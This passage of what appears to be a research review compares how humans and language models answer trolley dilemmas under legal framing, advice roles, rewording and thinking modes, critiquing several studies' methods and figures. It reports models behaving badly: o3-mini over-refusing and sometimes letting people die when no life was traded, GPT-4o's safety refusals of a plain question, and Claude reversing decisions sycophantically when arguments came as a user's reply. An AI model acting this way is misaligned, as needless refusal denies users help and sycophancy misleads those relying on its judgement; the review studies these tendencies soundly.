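| Switch | 5 | 4.80 | 4.91 |
| Switch | 15 | 5.48 | 5.52 |
| Footbridge | 5 | 2.62 | 2.09 |
| Footbridge | 15 | 3.74 | 2.80 |

Advising rather than deciding made no significant difference in the switch case. In the footbridge case, it made students less willing to recommend the push, by about 0.3 standard deviations when five lives were at stake and 0.5 when fifteen were. The difference between the two cases was far larger, accounting for about 31% of the variation in answers on the researchers' measure, compared with 1% for the difference between deciding and advising.

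Xiao and colleagues interpret the result through construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about matters that are distant from them, including other people's affairs. Advisers were less utilitarian, which seems at odds with the researchers' own statement that greater distance draws attention to the outcome and away from the process.

The other explanation in the paper is moral hypocrisy, a double standard for oneself and others. But the students weren't condemning Mr. Zhang for something they would excuse in themselves. A stranger who pushes a man to his death on their advice has to live with the guilt and may be prosecuted. Someone might accept those burdens himself but be unwilling to impose them on another person. He may also doubt his right to involve someone else in a killing. On this reading, the students apply the same moral views to two different acts,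 pushing the man and telling someone else to do it.

The experiment doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Deciders were asked what should be done and advisers what they would suggest, so the question changed slightly along with the role. The participants were all male students from one country, so the size of the effect may differ in other people.

### Stories that really happened

People who dismiss runaway trolleys as silly might answer differently if the story were realistic. Körner and Deutsch compared standard dilemmas with 38 based on historical events. Their 545 German-speaking participants rated the appropriateness of the proposed act at 3.5 out of 7 in the standard dilemmas and 4.0 in the historical ones about killing. The corresponding ratings from their 244 participants living in the United States were 4.2 and 4.7. The historical set also included dilemmas about saving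 people and about norms other than killing, and neither sample showed a significant overall difference between the types of dilemma.

Ratings depended much more on the case than on whether it had happened. German speakers rated separating conjoined twins, which would kill one and save the other, at 5.5, but rated killing the ship's boy in the lifeboat at 3.0. A researcher who used one of these stories for a legal question and the other for a moral question could easily find a large "legal" effect that came from the difference between the stories.

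Across all the dilemmas, those that participants found more plausible still received more approval, with a correlation of 0.49 in the German-speaking sample and 0.63 in the American one. German speakers rated the footbridge as the least plausible of the 15 standard dilemmas they saw, and they rated pushing the man 2.3 for appropriateness, compared with 4.0 for pulling the lever. Körner and Deutsch suggest that low realism may help explain why people answer the footbridge case differently. A person who doubts that a body can stop a trolley may expect all six people to die if the man is pushed.

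Such doubts can't explain the whole gap. The trolley in the loop case also stops only because it hits someone, yet 72% of the website's visitors chose the sacrifice. The transplant case is an even better counterexample, because German speakers found it more plausible than the average standard dilemma but still gave killing the healthy patient 1.6 out of 7, the lowest rating of all.

Predicting what people do is a tougher test for hypothetical answers. Körner and Deutsch conclude from earlier research that answers to trolley-style dilemmas predict behaviour in similar situations weakly or not at all. In the shock-machine experiment, most people spared the five mice both when they thought the shock was real and when they only imagined it. The hypothetical version was therefore a fair guide to what most people would do, although the share who spared the five mice differed by 18 percentage points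 between the two versions.

Participants' questionnaire scores did not predict their individual choices, perhaps because people act differently from how they say they would, or because their attitude to killing a human being is a poor guide to their attitude to giving a mouse a non-lethal shock. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to ask the same people about the mice beforehand, though some might then act as they had said just to be consistent.

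### Framing effects among moral philosophers

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce order effects or framing effects. This is evidence against the "expertise defence", which holds that someone who has studied these cases for years should have more settled opinions about them. Philosophers have used this defence to argue that experiments on the public reveal little about philosophers' own judgements.

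Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* widened the test with a large online study of moral philosophers and laypeople. Each participant read five scenarios, each worded to either raise or lower agreement with a moral claim. In one, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. A man called Carl can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The facts were the same in both versions, and all participants had already read about both results.

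Across the five scenarios combined, the wording had a significant effect on both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not significant. The strongest effect came from a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, which describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. This was the only scenario with a clearly significant effect on the philosophers, and they probably knew it better than any of the others.

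The shark scenario affected laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a genuine advantage of expertise, but they concede that one might be sceptical because the finding would not survive a correction for the number of tests they ran.

These are the purest cases of wording changing an answer, and they are hard to justify as different readings of the question. One commenter on the study suggested that "killed" may lead people to imagine that Carl intends to kill. The researchers replied that nothing in the story supports this, so laypeople who read it that way would be misreading the case. Under either explanation, people may have been undecided and let the last clause settle their answer, so the wording need not have overturned a firm opinion.

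One scenario in the study also bears on the supposed hypocrisy of advisers. It tested whether people judge an act differently when they are the ones performing it, as earlier research had reported for both philosophers and laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect in either group and think there probably isn't one. This makes it less likely that a general double standard explains the Chinese students' answers, and more likely that something about giving advice does.

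### Comparison with a change in the law

The table compares some of these effects with the effect of legality in Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's experiment. It gives each shift in average ratings as a share of the distance between the two ends of the scale.

| What changed | Shift |
|---|---|
| The act was illegal, not legal | 17% |
| The victim was a means, not a side effect (Bago and colleagues) | 12% to 18% |
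| The agent pushed with a pole instead of using a switch (Bago and colleagues) | 7% to 14% |
| Advising instead of deciding, footbridge case (Xiao and colleagues) | 11% to 19% |
| Advising instead of deciding, switch case (Xiao and colleagues) | 1% to 2% |

The effect of legality is near the top of the range, but the comparison overstates it. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's participants saw several versions of the same story, while participants in the other two studies saw only one version of each. The 17% is also the difference between calling the act legal and calling it illegal. Compared with a story that didn't mention the law, calling the act illegal moved the average by only 8%, less than asking students to advise Mr. Zhang about the push did.

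## Experiments that give models legal principles or legal questions

Telling people that an act is illegal makes them judge it more harshly. Researchers studying language models have mostly instead given a model a principle of the kind courts use, told it to respect the law, or asked it questions that lawyers ask. A model may respond to one of these treatments but not to another.

### Human dignity as an instruction

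Engel and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments out of concern for the rule of law. Judges have to apply the legislature's principles rather than their own, so a model that advises judges should be able to do the same. They gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3-mini. The models answered either with no guiding principle or after one of three instructions, and repeated runs produced 65,575 answers.

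The strictest instruction, based on the German constitutional doctrine, forbids treating anyone merely as a means, however many lives that would save. A milder one allows the model to weigh dignity against the number of lives saved, and the last requires it to save as many lives as possible.

The table gives the intervention rates. Its three GPT-3.5 figures for the instructed conditions are derived from the pooled averages and the other two models' rates.

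| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o3-mini | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 79% | 76% | 64% |
| Dignity, no weighing of lives | 14% | 70% | 13% | 29% |
| Dignity, weighing allowed | 11% | 89% | 73% | 49% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 82% | 87% | 82% | 84% |

On average, people intervened in 52% of cases, less often than the uninstructed models. Engel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is "outright utilitarian" and essentially ignores the strict instruction, while o3-mini follows it faithfully. The models' answers to individual cases don't quite fit either description.

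In the switch case, GPT-4 pulled the lever every time in all four conditions. In the footbridge case, its answers depended heavily on the instruction. It never pushed the man under the strict instruction. With no instruction, it pushed him in about 6% of answers and abstained in half. It pushed him every time when told that dignity could be weighed, and 80% of the time when told to save as many lives as possible. Its answers under the strict instruction match the doctrine of double effect. They do not clearly violate a ban on using people as means, although a German constitutional lawyer might still object to pulling the lever.

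o3-mini refused too often. In seven of the 41 cases, pulling the lever saves at least one person and kills nobody, though it might sacrifice the player's savings or the Mona Lisa, or make a parcel late. A rule against trading lives gives no reason to refuse in these cases, and pulling the lever only in them would give an intervention rate of 17%. o3-mini's rate was 13%, so it must sometimes have let people die when no other life was at stake. It seems to have treated the instruction partly as a reason to do nothing.

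Engel and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini ignored the instruction to balance, because its rate fell only from 76% to 73%. That may be true, but the instruction doesn't specify how much weight dignity should have, so a model that already took both considerations into account would have no reason to change its answers. Testing this would require varying the number of people at risk to see whether the model needs a larger benefit before it accepts a sacrifice. GPT-4's response is stranger, because permission to balance raised its rate from 79% to 89%, slightly above the rate it reached when told to save as many lives as possible.

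### How abstentions change the picture

Engel and colleagues asked for one of two answers, but GPT-3.5 often gave neither. They counted these abstentions as decisions not to intervene. This greatly affects the results because GPT-3.5 supplied most of the answers.

| Instruction to GPT-3.5 | Abstained | Intervened, of all answers | Intervened, when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 54% | 70% |
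| Dignity, no weighing of lives | 69% | 14% | 44% |
| Dignity, weighing allowed | 80% | 11% | 54% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 5% | 82% | 87% |

If abstentions are counted as refusals to sacrifice anyone, GPT-3.5 agreed to a sacrifice slightly less often when it was allowed to weigh lives than when it was forbidden to, the opposite of what one would expect. With abstentions excluded, the results for the four instructions are in the expected order. The model followed the instructions when it answered, but any mention of dignity also made it far more likely to abstain.

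How abstentions count also affects the comparison between models. Without an instruction, GPT-4 intervened 25 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5 if abstentions count as refusals, but only 11 points more often if they don't. More than half of the apparent shift towards utilitarianism between the two models therefore came from GPT-4 abstaining less often. Not counting abstentions as refusals also raises the intervention rate for all three models together from 64% to 75%, which roughly doubles the gap between models and people.

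The 75% figure is probably too high, though. GPT-3.5 abstained in three-quarters of its uninstructed answers to the footbridge case, where it almost never chose to push. Dropping abstentions removes many answers to cases like that one, so easy cases make up a larger share of the rest. A fairer summary would report abstentions as a third answer, as Engel and colleagues do in a supplementary analysis. Distinguishing abstentions from recommendations to do nothing also matters when a model advises a judge, because only an abstention lets the judge know that the case is hard.

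### Why this is not yet a test of law against morality

The dignity instruction comes from constitutional law, but it mentions no constitution, statute or court. Its wording, that human dignity "should be the guiding factor", could equally express a moral principle. The experiment therefore measures how far models follow a stated principle. It can't show whether they would follow it more readily if it were presented as law, or what they would treat as the law if the prompt didn't state it. To isolate the effect of legal authority, researchers could use the same paragraph in two groups of runs, introducing it as binding constitutional law in one and as a widely held moral view in the other.

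"Intervention" is also a poor stand-in for a utilitarian answer in some of the dilemmas. In four of them, pulling the lever kills more people than it saves. In one, a person can save their best friend by killing five strangers. In another, a bystander can kill a man to save railway equipment worth five million dollars.

The transplant case has a worse defect. The sentence that introduces the lever reads "If you pull the lever, Bob will do nothing." Bob is the surgeon, so pulling the lever spares the healthy patient, yet the analysis counts it as the utilitarian choice. GPT-4 pulled the lever almost every time. Engel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was unresponsive to instructions, but on a literal reading its choice spared the healthy woman. In contrast, o3-mini always pulled the lever when told to save as many lives as possible and never did under the strict dignity instruction,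 which makes sense only if it took "intervene" to mean operating. The two models may therefore have been answering different questions. Engel and colleagues cite this case as suggestive evidence that reasoning models respond better to realistic dilemmas, but it can't support that claim.

### Telling a model to respect the law

Researchers can also tell a model to follow the law in general, rather than a particular doctrine. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested 14 models from six companies, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 27 scenarios from an online trolley game. They told each model to act as an ethics expert, to answer "without evasion" and to give a yes or no with an explanation. They used ten versions of the prompt, or frames, nine of which named an outlook to guide the expert. One of these was "lawful alignment",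 which Ding and colleagues describe as following institutional norms and statutes. Each model answered each scenario once in each frame, giving 3,780 answers, or 378 per frame.

They also checked by hand whether each explanation supported the answer. They called it a conflict when the explanation was against pulling the lever but the answer was yes, or the reverse.

| Frame | Intervention rate | Conflicts |
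|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| No outlook named | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Lawful alignment | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Adding the law cut the intervention rate from 66% to 37%, while adding deontology cut it by only three points. The 29-point drop is far too large to be chance. Of the experiments that give models legal material, this one comes closest to comparing law with morality, because it kept the scenarios and the form of answer the same.

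The effect of the legal frame is less clear. Ding and colleagues sort the models' legal reasoning into strict, mixed and "necessity-driven" schools, which suggests that the models supplied much of the law themselves. The division resembles one in the law itself, where the judges in Dudley and Stephens refused a defence of necessity but the Model Penal Code allows one. Some models may have assumed that pulling the lever is homicide and others that necessity justifies it.

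But the word "lawful" may simply suggest caution. The "safety first" frame has nothing to do with statutes, yet it lowered the intervention rate to 44%. Under the legal frame, models diverted the trolley onto themselves to save five people in only 29% of answers, although it is hard to name a law that forbids such a sacrifice. They ran over a cat to save five lobsters in only 12%. These results look more like a general preference for not intervening than like legal reasoning. Scenarios in which the law requires someone to act, like those designed for the CNI model, could distinguish the two explanations.

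The weak effect of deontology is easier to understand. Engel and colleagues told their models that the number of lives doesn't count, and o3-mini's rate fell to 13%. The label "deontology" doesn't imply that the number of lives is irrelevant. Many deontologists would pull the lever in the ordinary switch case, and several of the game's scenarios involve no killing, so a rate of 63% doesn't by itself show a failure to follow the instruction.

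Ding and colleagues explain the 14% of answers that contained conflicts by saying that models state a rule, such as never harming the innocent, and then count lives when the stakes are high. That would be about 53 answers out of 378, compared with about 30 when the prompt named no outlook. Some of these may not be real contradictions, because a moderate deontologist can state the rule and then explain why a case is an exception. A reader who expects deontology to mean refusal could easily mark that as a conflict.

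The details of this study deserve less trust than its averages, because its table of scenarios misdescribes many of them. In the game, a rich man in the trolley's path offers the player $500,000 to divert it onto someone else, according to the text that Engel and colleagues reproduce. In Ding and colleagues' table, the player must pay a bribe of $1,000,000. The table also describes a level about a late Amazon package as one about killing a man "instead of five". The discussion of the results mentions the cat and the $500,000, which suggests that the models received the right texts and only the table is wrong, but this is a guess.

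The figures on bribery don't agree either. The main text says that models accepted the money only under egoism (12%) and family loyalty (75%). But the appendix gives 41% under utilitarianism, and another passage in the main text attributes the utilitarian frame's poor match with public opinion to models accepting bribes under it. The paper also states that 82% of the public favours self-sacrifice, but its table of votes gives 38%.

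### Votes in a trolley game as the human standard

Both studies compare models with players of *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a game on the website neal.fun. Ding and colleagues give the vote counts for June 2025. The first level, the ordinary switch case, had 15.3 million votes, and 73% were for pulling the lever. That is reasonably close to the 81% that Awad and colleagues found among visitors to their website.

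Vote totals this large remove sampling error but not other kinds of error. People played the game for fun, and the totals don't show who they were or how often they voted. The last level had only 6.9 million votes, so the percentages for later levels describe the minority who kept playing. Those players had also just answered several other trolley cases, and judging one case can change how people judge the next.

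Many of the voters were plainly joking. In the level about the Amazon package, pulling the lever saves a man's life but delays a delivery, and about 23% of the 10.6 million votes were for letting him die. Joke votes like these push lopsided results towards an even split. A model that answered exactly as sincere people do would therefore look more extreme than the benchmark, and more utilitarian in cases where most people would act.

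For 14 of their cases, Engel and colleagues instead used experiments by the legal scholar John Mikhail, some of which had very few participants. In the footbridge case, the benchmark is that nobody chose to push the man, but it comes from only two people, and about half of the respondents in the 42-country study chose to push him. The benchmark for a switch case with a man called Hank comes from 103 people, yet the overall average of 52% gives both of Mikhail's cases the same weight.

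The reported statistical significance of the gap between 52% and 64% means little for a related reason. The test treats the human side as 20,498 observations, one for each model answer, although there were only 41 human percentages. The models may well have been more willing to act than people, but this test doesn't show how confident we can be that they were.

Comparing case by case is more informative than comparing averages. When the share of people who intervened was 10 percentage points higher in one case than in another, the models' share was only about 3 points higher. The models didn't draw the same distinctions between cases as people did, although errors in the benchmark would also weaken the link between the two shares.

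Engel and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate how many people would intervene, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 6 (almost all). The human average was 3.27. GPT-3.5 estimated 4.41, while GPT-4's average estimate of 3.24 nearly matched the human average, even though GPT-4 chose to intervene much more often than people did. They infer from this that GPT "deliberately imposes its (utilitarian) will". A more modest reading is that predicting people's choices and making the choice are separate tasks, and that training a model to do one well doesn't determine how it does the other. A court that wanted to know how the public would view a case might get a better answer by asking the model for a prediction than by asking for its recommendation.

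### Legal questions put to the models of 2023

An older study, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), asked models the kind of question that comes up in court, whereas Engel and Ding asked them what to do. It repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. Developers have replaced all four models several times since, so the results are out of date, but they show why a close match with people can be misleading.

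Four of the eight experiments concerned legal matters: one on breaking rules, two on hindsight and one on consent. The other four covered intentional action, deception, moral values and causation. The table shows the correlation between each model's average answers and people's across the conditions of an experiment, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The experiment on intentional action had too few conditions for this measure. A dash marks a model that gave too few usable answers.

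| Experiment | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking (legal) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Hindsight, one outcome shown (legal) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown (legal) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Consent (legal) | 0.58 | – | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Deception | 0.96 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Moral values | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
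| Causation | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

There is no sign that the models matched people better or worse on legal questions than on moral ones. The correlations vary more within each group of questions than between the two groups.

The experiment on rule-breaking is the most directly relevant to legal framing. Its stories varied whether someone had broken the text of a rule, its purpose, both or neither, and whether the purpose was morally good or bad. The original participants, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland, were more likely to find a violation when someone had gone against a good purpose. Going against a bad purpose made no significant difference. All four models also gave good purposes more weight than bad ones. Moral judgement therefore affected the answers of both students and models, even though the question was whether someone had broken a rule. If the same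 holds for sacrificial dilemmas, a model that approves of pulling the lever may also be more likely to find that the operator broke no law.

In the hindsight experiments, people and models answered questions about negligence, blame and punishment after a risky act that either did or didn't end badly. People and most of the models judged the same act more harshly if it ended badly, but the effect was much larger in the models. The largest effect among people was 0.83 standard deviations, while the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. This is partly because a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and when answers vary less, the same difference equals more standard deviations. Almeida and colleagues found this lack of variety in most of their experiments, though not in the one on rule-breaking.

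Seeing both outcomes side by side makes people less sensitive to luck, at least when they judge risk and negligence. The outcome had no significant effect on GPT-4's answers to these questions, while most of its effects on Llama 2's answers grew. Yet the models' answers correlated more strongly with people's in this experiment than in any other, probably in large part because some answers were percentages and others were ratings from 1 to 7. Any respondent who used both scales properly would give large and small numbers in the same places as people did. Gemini Pro's correlation was 0.95, even though the outcome had no significant effect on its answers.

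The models' judgements about consent differed from people's in direction, not only in degree. The stories described someone who thought carefully before agreeing to something, someone who could have but didn't bother, and someone who was incapable of careful thought. People rated the careless person's consent at least as valid as the careful person's, while every model that gave enough answers rated it less valid. Almeida and colleagues point out that the models' view is arguably closer to the traditional view among philosophers and lawyers that consent has to be autonomous.

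### Models as judges between two advocates

None of these experiments included arguments, which real courts hear before they decide. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how arguments affect a model's decisions. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Various models, run with more or less reasoning to give 20 set-ups, acted as judges. Each set-up read the facts and one argument from each side, then named a winner.

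Random assignment put each advocate on both sides equally often. If a judge decided only on the merits, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, it is |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25.

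Every judge was persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63% and about 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the less persuadable judges, and several open models were among the more persuadable.

Some persuadability is desirable, since there would be no point in hearing a party who couldn't change the judge's mind. A low score isn't necessarily a good sign. The smallest GPT-5 model, with its reasoning turned down, had one of the lowest scores because it could hardly tell a good argument from a bad one. It changed its decision in 58% of cases when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties, and in 82% when they showed it only the argument against its original view.

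Across all the judges, swapping the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of cases. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters substantially, but some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models don't always repeat their answers. The two Gemini set-ups gave their more common answer in 89% and 92% of runs when they read no arguments. At those rates, two identical runs would disagree between 8% and 20% of the time, so the 11% of decisions that changed with the order could be ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning gave its more common answer in 97% of runs without arguments, so two identical runs would disagree at most 6% of the time. Swapping the order changed 18% of its decisions, which looks like a real effect.

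Claude's decisions also depended strongly on the form of the conversation. In the same set-up, Claude departed from its earlier decision in 11% of cases when the prompt contained only the opposing argument, and in 55% when the prompt also included that decision and presented the argument as a user's reply to it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was slightly less likely to change its mind when it could see its earlier decision.

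To test whether the judges responded to legal substance or to style, the study had a model argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Content therefore made some difference, but the stronger advocates' advantage did not come mainly from knowing the original arguments.

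These cases were hard by design, and so are sacrificial dilemmas. A researcher could easily produce a gap of ten or twenty points between a legal and a moral version of a dilemma by mentioning the victim first in one and the five people first in the other. Asking one version as a follow-up in the same conversation could have an even larger effect. Measuring the effect of the law would require balancing the order of the arguments and starting a new conversation for each run.

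### Responsibility without a legal consequence

In court, a finding of responsibility usually has a consequence, such as a penalty or a duty to pay. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that models separate responsibility from consequences on moral questions. In the paper's stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. The study gave the stories to 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

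People and models both held Patient B responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, compared with 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from other models. Most models chose to allocate it at random. They also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at an average of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

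The kidney saves one life whoever receives it, so the choice isn't between a utilitarian answer and a deontological one. It is closer to the question in Holmes, where Justice Baldwin told the jury that people on an equal footing must draw lots. The models treated the patients as equals in this sense, but the people mostly did not.

Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that chose the random option after rating Patient B highly responsible. Most of it acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the other evidence. The preference for chance persisted when the researchers described the random option as flipping a coin, and when they asked only about the allocation. However, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini gave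 the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

The models also assigned Patient B far less responsibility when B had no access to information about the risk, whereas people's ratings hardly changed. Among the models without extended reasoning, the share of answers that gave the kidney to Patient A fell from 37.4% when B knew the risk to 12.6% when B couldn't easily have known. Much of the law of negligence also depends on what a person ought to have known.

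Word choice also seems to have affected the models' answers. The models were much less willing to say that missing out on the kidney was Patient B's "fault" than that B was "responsible" for it, while people showed no comparable difference. The comparison is rough because the two questions came from different sets of stories and used different scales. Still, a study that asks about legal fault in one condition and moral responsibility in the other could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the legal framing.

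Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether a legal frame would close the gap between judgement and consequence. The newest models they tested date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The answer could depend on what the law says. A model told to apply a hospital rule giving priority to patients who didn't cause their own illness might follow it, as o3-mini followed the instruction about dignity, or it might keep choosing at random and call the rule unfair. A model told only to decide "lawfully" would first have to guess whether such a rule exists.

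## Experiments that reword a dilemma put to models

Adding the law to a prompt also changes its wording, and wording alone can change a model's answer. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported that the original ChatGPT gave highly inconsistent moral advice and that this advice influenced people's judgements more than they realised. Researchers have since tested newer models with many rewordings, including some that should not affect a moral judgement and others that change what the question means.

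### The dispute over a "utilitarian turn"

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They told each model "You know the Trolley Problem", asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no, plus the number of people who would die. o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. In the footbridge case, o1-mini answered yes to pushing the man 40.1% of the time and GPT-4o never did. They suggested that models may become more utilitarian as they get better at reasoning.

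In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. He could not include o1-mini, which OpenAI had withdrawn. He then tried three changes to the prompt. One reversed the order of the answers to "No or Yes", one described the case in full instead of naming it, and one asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the share of yes answers in the switch case, from 100 runs each. Brackets show the share of replies without a clear answer, where it exceeded 5%.

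| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% (69%) | 14% (72%) | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% (14%) | 94% (6%) | 94% (6%) | 97% |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o scored low because the request for personal advice triggered safety refusals, not because of a commitment to a rule against killing. He is right that a refusal isn't a moral answer. Of GPT-4o's 100 replies to the original prompt, 21 were plain refusals and 48 discussed the problem without choosing. Counting all 69 as decisions not to pull the lever would make GPT-4o look strongly deontological.

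But refusals explain only part of the gap. When GPT-4o did choose, it said yes 14 times and no 17 times, so leaving out the other replies raises its share of yes answers to 45%, far short of 99%. Himmelreich also tried "Should you pull the lever?" GPT-4o then gave a clear answer in 97 of 100 runs, and 59 of those answers were no. The wording must therefore have affected which answer it gave as well as whether it answered.

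The question "Should I...?" cannot be the only trigger either, because the version that described the case asked it too, and GPT-4o said yes every time. The trouble seems to arise when the prompt asks for advice about a case that it names but does not describe. Some of GPT-4o's replies reasonably asked which version of the trolley problem the user meant. The two successful versions, as printed in Himmelreich's supplement, also omit the request for the number of deaths, which may have helped.

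The idea of a utilitarian turn fails for the switch case. Once the prompt describes the case, all four models say yes at least 94% of the time, so reasoning can barely raise the rate. Himmelreich's other counterexample, GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on the original prompt, is much weaker. When he asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, so that "yes" meant leaving it alone, GPT-4o-mini still said yes in 91% of runs, while o3 and o3-mini never did. GPT-4o-mini seems to favour the word "yes" when asked about the switch, as Himmelreich acknowledges in his notes.

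On 5 March, GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same version answered yes to the same prompt in 14% of 100 runs. The rate had stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% throughout the first session, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the safety filters around the model, but he hadn't recorded the identifier that might have revealed this.

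### What survived for the footbridge

The results for pushing the man are less tidy. Brackets again show replies without a clear answer, where they exceeded 5%.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% |

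Himmelreich considers the original finding partly confirmed. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models often recommended pushing and the other two never did. Most of this difference did not appear with the original prompt, because the reasoning models mostly refused to answer it or said no. In 28 of the replies that Pfeffer and colleagues collected, o1-mini took the footbridge question for a real emergency and directed the user to mental health services, which is a reasonable reply to a stranger but not evidence about whether the model is utilitarian.

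Asking whether pushing was "permissible" had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o-mini almost never recommended pushing, yet usually called it permissible. A person could consistently hold both views. o3's answers are harder to reconcile, because it recommended pushing in 43% of runs but called it permissible in only 9%, and an act that one should do must be permissible. The "permissible" prompt also named the dilemma without describing it, so either change could have caused the drop. Himmelreich calls his versions "semantically equivalent", but replacing "should" with "permissible" changes the meaning, unlike reversing the answers.

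### Thinking switched on and off

Two reasoning models and two others differ in many ways besides reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with thinking mode on and off, which left their weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged. Madur gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, three times with thinking mode off or at its minimum and three times with it on.

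Thinking changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Some changes are probably noise, since three identical runs gave different verdicts in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Thinking produced no general move towards utilitarianism. The share of answers that a model itself labelled utilitarian rose by about five percentage points for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 and barely changed for the others, though these labels may not reliably show how a model reached its verdict.

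Madur also reports that thinking brought the models closer together on 21 disputed scenarios, where the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. He treats this as only suggestive. He also chose those scenarios because the models had disagreed on them when thinking was off. If some of that disagreement was due to chance, agreement would rise on a second run in either mode, and it would fall on the scenarios where the models had been unanimous. It did fall slightly on those, and overall agreement was the same in both modes.

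The experiment is a limited test of reasoning because Claude used an average of 33 tokens to think, roughly a sentence or two, while Qwen used 2,639. A larger token budget might have changed more of Claude's verdicts.

Madur's most reassuring result is that paraphrasing a scenario rarely changed a model's verdict. He wrote ten scenarios in two equivalent forms, and every model in both modes gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which also held scenarios constant and varied the framing of the prompt, concludes that models must reproduce their own reasoning consistently before anyone can meaningfully give them external values. Madur's result suggests that this is too pessimistic about recent models' verdicts, though perhaps not about their reasoning. With only ten pairs, however, each model's true rate of agreement could be some 20 points away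 from the measured one. He also used the same structured answer format throughout, so he didn't test the kind of change that strongly affected GPT-4o.

### Labels, and a preference for "no"

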